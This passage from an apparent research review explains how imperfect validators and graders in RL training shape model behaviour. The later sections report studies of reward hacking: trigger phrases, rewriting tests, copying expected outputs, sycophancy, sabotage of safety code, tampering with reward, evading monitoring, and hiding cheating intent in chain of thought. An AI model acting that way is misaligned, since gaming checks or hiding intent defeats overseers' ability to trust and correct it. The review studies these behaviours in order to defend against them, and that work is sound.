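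4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become likelier and answers with negative advantages become less likely. Larger advantages cause larger adjustments.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If the validator also accepts one of the wrong answers, the average rises to 0.375 and all three passing answers get +1.29, which is a quarter less than the correct answers had before. Training now reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones.

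| Group of eight answers | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, all verdicts right | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct, one wrong answer accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two correct, one of them rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| None correct, one wrong answer accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A false acceptance has its largest effect on a problem the model can't yet solve, because no correct answer is rewarded alongside it. If all eight answers get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

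### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a validator accepts any wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects any correct one with probability *r*. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − *r*, and a wrong one receives *a*. The difference, 1 − *a* − *r*, is *J*, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Random errors therefore shrink the reward gap between correct and wrong answers to *J* times what it would be with an error-free validator.

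If a validator accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so *J* is 0.7. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.275. Correct answers then earn 0.525 more than the average, and wrong answers earn 0.175 less. With perfect verdicts, these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the validator's errors shrink both to 70% of their proper size. Dividing the gaps by the standard deviation of the rewards changes this figure to about 68% in this example.

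Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If *p* is the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong, then in the simplest case

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. A validator with a *J* of 0.5 should need about twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same point. The formula also implies that a model learns little from problems it nearly always gets right or wrong, and nothing from a problem it never solves.

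To test the effect of wrong verdicts, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped a chosen share of the verdicts at random and ran each set-up five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | False acceptances | False rejections | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
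| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory. The claim that errors change only the speed of learning is less certain, because training ended after 1,410 steps and the models with noisy rewards had not caught up by then.

In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, false acceptances do slightly more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues' main formula explains this better than their predictions for late training. They connect the result with those predictions, under which a validator that makes no false rejections should do better. On a problem that the model gets right 13% of the time, the signal *J*/σ is more than twice as strong with false rejections alone as with false acceptances alone, because false acceptances add many undeserved passes to the group.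 Once the model gets most answers right, the signal is stronger with false acceptances alone. False acceptances should therefore do more harm than false rejections on hard problems and less on easy ones.

A positive *J* doesn't guarantee improvement in practice. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by Lv, Xie and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 problems after they flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and 75.9% with correct rewards. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though *J* was still 0.4. The paper also describes a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to Rad and colleagues' own analysis, such a penalty makes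 the model settle at a level that depends on *J*, so longer training might not close the gap.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because nothing in an answer predicts them. But many real errors are *systematic*, meaning they depend on some feature of the answer, such as a keyword or a format. If the validator passes answers because they have that feature, and the model can produce it, training will make the feature more common.

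In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They started with a correct validator and added one kind of error at a time. They then trained a new copy of each model for 500 steps and measured its accuracy with the correct validator.

| Validator used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
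|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
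| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage to Qwen, as did a systematic false rejection, which the model could avoid by using another format. Egashira and colleagues write that random errors delay training but have little effect on the final result, though OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the validator rejected half its correct answers.

The two keywords had very different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", a model typically opened with that word and then did the arithmetic properly. Its accuracy stopped improving once nearly every answer contained the word, because every answer then passed and all the advantages were zero. With "python", the model wrote what looked like a Python program and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. Training kept rewarding this until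 the model had almost stopped doing real arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have received from a correct validator. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest and negative if they tend to be worse. They then trained separate models with dozens of three-word triggers. The following examples show the pattern.

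| Trigger | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "Reason step by" appeared in the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was just as strongly associated with bad answers but rarer, so the model learned to do sums properly before it discovered that trigger. A trigger is most dangerous when it is common at the start of training and tends to accompany wrong answers.

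The validator's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will do. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the validator accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The validator then made fewer false acceptances at the start, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to aim too high or too low. The harm from a trigger also depends on the model and on how reliably the trigger works. The "python" trigger did no harm to a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word. When "python" got wrong answers accepted only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it.

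These were planted errors on a simple task, but the main results held up over three repeated runs and on a model with 32 billion parameters. Model judges can have similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers trained a model with rewards from a judge that sometimes passed empty reasoning phrases. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 94.3% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment in which five of ten runs with a pass/fail judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. It settled into doing so within about 170 steps.

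### Wrong code that earned rewards and did little harm

Some persistent false acceptances cause much less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a set of beginners' problems. Zhang used the original tests, about three per task, to reward one version, and a stricter set, about 105 per task, to reward the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time.

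The model trained with the weaker tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new tasks, where Zhang graded both versions with strict tests, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Zhang had said in advance that a loss below 1.5 points would be acceptable. Two other small models also met this standard.

This was partly because the weak tests were more accurate than they looked. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the strict tests, and judged only 47.6% of them to be wrong. Many of the others had failed because the strict tests were faulty or used inputs that the task didn't allow. Even so, the weak tests rewarded more than 1,300 wrong programs.

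The wrong programs apparently shared little that the model could learn. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake, and about 15% of rewards went to programs that failed the strict tests throughout training. Training with the weak tests didn't correct existing mistakes, but it also didn't teach the model a trick that worked on many tasks.

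The result is reassuring only for short training runs with small models. Training improved scores by only about two or three points, and the data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be around a third of that benefit. Zhang also found signs of a larger loss on new tasks whose own tests were weak, but this didn't replicate clearly in the other two models.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"

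In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. Each time the model attempted a problem, they decided at random whether to reverse every test result for that group of answers. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. These estimates come from three to six runs and only 90 test problems. For the 20% condition, the 95% interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

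In the other paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Of the answers that Zhu and Kang first collected as wrong, 16.4% turned out to be correct, so a study that doesn't check whether its "wrong" answers are really wrong may underestimate the harm that wrong answers do.

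The two results are compatible because the errors were different. When Plesner and colleagues reversed a whole group, every advantage in it kept its size but changed sign. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one. Reversing 20% of groups therefore leaves an average advantage that is 60% of the correct size and still has the correct sign. The model will probably get the correct reward the next time it attempts the same problem.

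When a question's reference answer is wrong, the validator rejects every correct answer and accepts a mistake that the model is likely to make. *J* is then negative for that question, even if it is high on average over the whole set, and the model is trained toward the same mistake each time the question is repeated. Flipping rewards at random doesn't reproduce this consistent error.

Plesner and colleagues' other experiments also show that the kind of error matters. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, not whole groups, reduced the best score by about four points, although *J* was the same as when they reversed 10% of groups. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The researchers also trained models with two model judges in place of the tests. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 achieved with correct rewards, and 0.704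 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They don't claim that every imperfect verifier is good enough, and they warn that their random errors don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

### The dispute over random rewards

Training can improve a model's accuracy even when the reward ignores the answer, although such a reward has a *J* of zero and should teach nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gains disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

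Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- *A side effect of the algorithm.* GRPO usually limits how far one step can change the model, a technique called clipping. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well on these problems.
- *Memorised problems.* Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark that the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
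- *A strong starting model.* Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026), find the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains. They also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

Memorisation is the simplest explanation for why the gains faded on newer problems, but it doesn't obviously explain the gains in other models. The experiments used different instructions, models and clipping rules, so the dispute remains open. Researchers can check whether a validator caused an improvement by also training with random rewards and by testing on problems published after the model was trained. If random rewards improve the model as much as the validator's rewards do, the validator probably isn't responsible for the improvement.

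The dispute affects much of the other evidence on RLVR too. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results each come from a single run. The review found no training studies on validators for agents that carry out long tasks, although people increasingly want to train such agents.

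### What the remedies gain

If a validator's errors are mostly rejections of correct work, a second check can review the answers it rejects. In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues used a small language model as the second check. *Checking the Checkers* reports a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more computing time per step. The paper doesn't report how often the second check accepted wrong answers, which matters because an answer needs to pass only one of the two checks.

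Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used the same second check with less success. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based validator | Model judge alone | Validator and second check | Second check and gradient correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
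| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Adding the second check worsened results for three of the four models. Training on the judge's verdicts alone produced even worse results. The best results came from *gradient correction*, which adjusts the training step to account for the validator's known error rates.

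One version applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward by subtracting the false-acceptance rate and dividing by *J*. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, *J* is 0.7, so a pass counts as 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a fail as −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. The average reward for a wrong answer is zero. Individual rewards become very noisy when *J* is small, because the formula divides by it.

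The version in the table avoids that division and needs only the false-rejection rate. It gives a pass a weight of 0.2 and a fail a weight of −0.8. These weights average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the training step pushes only against wrong answers. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-rejection rate during training by sending a random sample of rejections to the second check. The trainer has to apply either correction after GRPO compares rewards within the group, because that comparison would otherwise cancel it.

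Training with gradient correction beat training with the uncorrected validator by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It helped far more in a test with planted errors, where the validator rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong ones. In that test, training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, although *J* was positive for every format. Training with correction raised it to 31.9%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from allowing for the validator's errors, since Egashira and colleagues regard the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers even when it used the true error rates, and nobody has tested it on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

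Wrong reference answers have to be found and corrected. Weak tests can also be repaired, and a trainer can look for them with little compute before training starts. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the strict ones. The count predicted well which tasks would later reward faulty programs (rank correlation 0.80). *Checking the Checkers* reports that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those undeserved rewards, and that Rajan's automated repair process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Such repairs make the training reward more accurate, but they may add little to the model's ability where errors are as scattered as in Zhang's study.

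When a model can trigger a validator's errors, trainers can use a correct validator some of the time. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step was mostly enough to get past the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using one every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Few trainers could use a perfect validator that often, if they had one at all.

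Another option is to train the judge to reject the tricks. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which this reduced the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Checking the validator during training

A trainer can't rely on a validator's error rates measured before training, because training changes the model's answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning, but a validator could also miss more wrong answers as a model improves during training.

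The trainer should therefore periodically have a fresh sample of answers marked by people or a more reliable check, and estimate both kinds of error each time. The sample should include passed answers that look alike, since a phrase or format that suddenly becomes common may be triggering the passes. The trainer also needs a separate set of problems, marked by a check that is not used in the reward. In Plesner and colleagues' run with the smaller judge, the score on such problems peaked at step 39 and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising.

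## What AI systems learn from the way they are graded

During training, a model's reward can keep rising after its real performance has stopped improving. The habits the model learns instead depend on how the check works, such as whether it gives credit for admitting ignorance or looks only at the final output. Researchers have linked several of these features to particular habits, and have found that learning to cheat on coding tasks can also lead to other behaviour that nobody rewarded.

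### Why models guess

Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), traces confident errors like these to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and it will make some errors on facts that follow no pattern. The second stage could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for that.

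Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% confident in its best answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's confidence is *p*, its expected score for answering is

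*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. "I don't know" still scores zero.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing at 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

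Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, and on average gets 64 right and 36 wrong. It outscores the first under ordinary marking, but its average score falls to 28 if a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

The incentive is the same when grades are used as the training reward. If the only correct answer among eight attempts in a GRPO group is a lucky guess, training reinforces that guess and discourages the other seven equally, whether they were wrong answers or "I don't know".

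Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores no better than one that submits a broken patch.

Kalai and colleagues show which answer earns the best score, but they did not train a model under both marking schemes to see how much its behaviour changes. Developers can also penalise errors in training however public benchmarks score them, so part of the pressure is indirect and comes from leaderboards where a cautious model looks worse.

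The proposal also depends on the model being able to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If it is right 70% of the time but can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, a three-point penalty gives it an expected score of −0.2 per question, and it would score higher by never answering. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies by user, and Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories for something like a biography with one wrong date.

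### Shortcuts that produce the right output

A model that guesses has at least attempted the question, but if a check looks only at the output, a model may be able to pass without attempting the task.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts of this kind on the logic benchmark mentioned earlier. Each task describes several trains and labels each one as going east or west. A good answer is a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut answer only lists the labels, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", and so on. The original check passes both, because it tests only whether the answer gives each train the right label.

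Helff and colleagues wrote a second check that renames the trains and cars and changes nothing else. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train 0 anymore. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the second.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
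| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 disguised one of its shortcuts as a rule, but the "rule" only listed particular cars by name.

Helff and colleagues found that none of the eight models they classed as trained without RLVR took a shortcut, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. This conclusion is too strong, since they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. The comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is better evidence, because the newer model had the same kind of training for longer.

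The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each trained for about 500 steps with a different check as the reward. The scores of the model trained with the original check rose together on both checks until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the model trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run for each check and used one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the check.

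### Cheating inherited from training examples

A model may already tend to cheat when reinforcement learning starts. Developers often begin by fine-tuning it on worked answers from a stronger model, keeping only the answers that pass a check. Any answer that passed by cheating stays in the training data.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and target and another with the test, and it can edit both. It earns the training reward by passing the test. The researchers also checked the arithmetic separately, so they could tell exactly when a model had cheated.

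OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 worked answers, and 15,599 passed the test. In about 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, it had cheated without being asked to. Without fine-tuning on these answers, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

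The share of cheats in the examples also matters. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smaller models, cheated in about 80% of attempts after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, 5% of which were cheats.

The habit also carried over to other tasks. Before any of this training, a model monitor classed 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions on HumanEval as cheating, and afterwards it classed 38% as cheating. In the arithmetic game the model had rewritten the test so that it always passed, whereas on HumanEval it copied expected answers from the visible tests into its code. The exact percentages are uncertain because the monitor's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial (kappa between 0.60 and 0.81).

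Removing the cheats before fine-tuning worked best. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy. This requires an accurate check, but the developer has to run it only once. Reducing the reward for detected tampering also worked, and didn't require knowing the right answer. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it too, but they also reduced honest success, to zero with the strictest version.

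*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tried another remedy on the same game, adding a reward learned from human demonstrations. The model solved almost as many problems as one trained on the exact arithmetic check, and it rarely cheated, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The method needs demonstrations that are mostly good.

### Flattery

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

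OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that the company had made together. One was an additional training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial was poor evidence because it measured approval, which flattery increases. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it came after the event and can't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

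The problem remains when a model judge replaces the public. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the tricks that models learn when a judge marks them against a rubric.

### A careless judge and an incomplete rubric

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with answers graded by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

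To measure the judge's mistakes, a panel of three leading models applied the same rubric to the same answers. The error count, taken every 25 steps, was the number of criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied but all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | The same, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
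| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but didn't make the required point.

To find faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

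The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. A better judge can't fix this, because it would still be applying the same incomplete rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise errors and padding, but they haven't tested this, and nobody can list every way an answer can be bad.

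Only one model was trained in each set-up. The panel also consisted of models, and doctors might value the extra completeness more than they did. But the same three models judged both times, so the reversal comes from the rubric and not from a change of judge.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that cheating on coding tasks can lead to much worse behaviour. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat, using either invented documents or hints in its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, and it learned to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail.

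The model also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When working on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Safety training with ordinary chat requests made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

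Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the cheating made the wider misbehaviour more likely. This may be because a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to ignore its instructions.

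Later studies partly support these results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but inoculation prompting kept them about as well behaved as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as acceptable. The model's answers then favoured cheating, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's answers about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave after more training.

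Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the remedy may depend on the model or the set-up. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

Anthropic's follow-up, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, suggests a narrower explanation for the misbehaviour. The researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well where there was no clear grader. It may therefore have learned to pursue reward by any means rather than to be harmful in general. This explanation might not apply to every model, since Jose and Stastny's measure of misalignment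 includes scenarios without an obvious grader, such as one where the model can frame a colleague to expand its own role.

OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI reports that, during training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

### Design choices and their costs

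Tests are safest where the model can neither read nor change them. *Countdown-Code* recommends read-only test files and an automatic comparison that detects tampering. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one project reduced exploits of its agent graders from 6.5% to 0.8% by strengthening the graders, without lowering task success. However, someone has to do this work for each environment, and hidden tests are more likely to enforce requirements that the instructions leave out.

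Trainers should vary a test as well as hide it, because a model can find a fixed test's weaknesses by trial and error, as with the "python" trigger described in the previous section. Helff and colleagues varied theirs by changing the names. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. It marks all the answers to a question against the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Varying the test makes each reward less precise, since it reflects only part of the standard, and a person has to find changes that don't alter the right answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) instead applies fuzz testing to the validator before training starts. This finds faults without the expense of training a model, but only those that the generated inputs expose.

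Giving credit for abstaining, or deducting points for errors, discourages guessing. The trainer has to choose the penalty and make sure that the check can distinguish a considered "I don't know" from an empty reply. A larger drawback is that the model may stop trying. On a problem that it always gets wrong, admitting ignorance scores higher than any attempt, so training reinforces it. That is desirable when the model is asked for a stranger's birthday, but on a hard mathematics problem it could stop the model from ever finding a solution. The penalty therefore suits questions of fact better than problems that the model is still learning to solve.

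Reviewers should regularly read some of the work that earned the highest rewards, because successful tricks will be concentrated there. OpenAI reported that grading a GDPval task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. At that rate, reading 50 similar pieces of work would take about 91 hours and cost $4,300. Models can do some of the searching. *Checking the Checkers* describes an auditing agent that flagged all six runs in which a model had learned to exploit a planted bias in its judge. But a detector for coding agents scored at most 0.4 out of 1 on the subtler cheats, so an automated audit that finds no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

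Trainers should also track a more trusted measure beside the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model). *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one of these runs, the training reward diverged from the trusted measure near step 450. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the panel's scores had already peaked, but the training reward never indicated when to stop.

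Each of these checks requires extra judging. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, had a panel of three leading models mark every criterion. They also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model being trained write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

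The trusted judge can fail too. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that learned to fool both the judge used to train them and the stronger, trusted judge, and that won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. People should therefore check a sample of the trusted judge's verdicts.

Graders should not see the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. The model learned to hide its intention and often continued to cheat. If the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, the model has less incentive to disguise it, and a monitor can still check it for misbehaviour.

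The trainer then has to leave plans to cheat unpunished even when the model states them openly, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax". The trainer also can't use the chain of thought to reject right answers that rest on invalid reasoning, though a task can ask for a separate written explanation for the grader to mark. AISI found that even ungraded reasoning can leave out the cheating, so monitors also need to check the model's actions.
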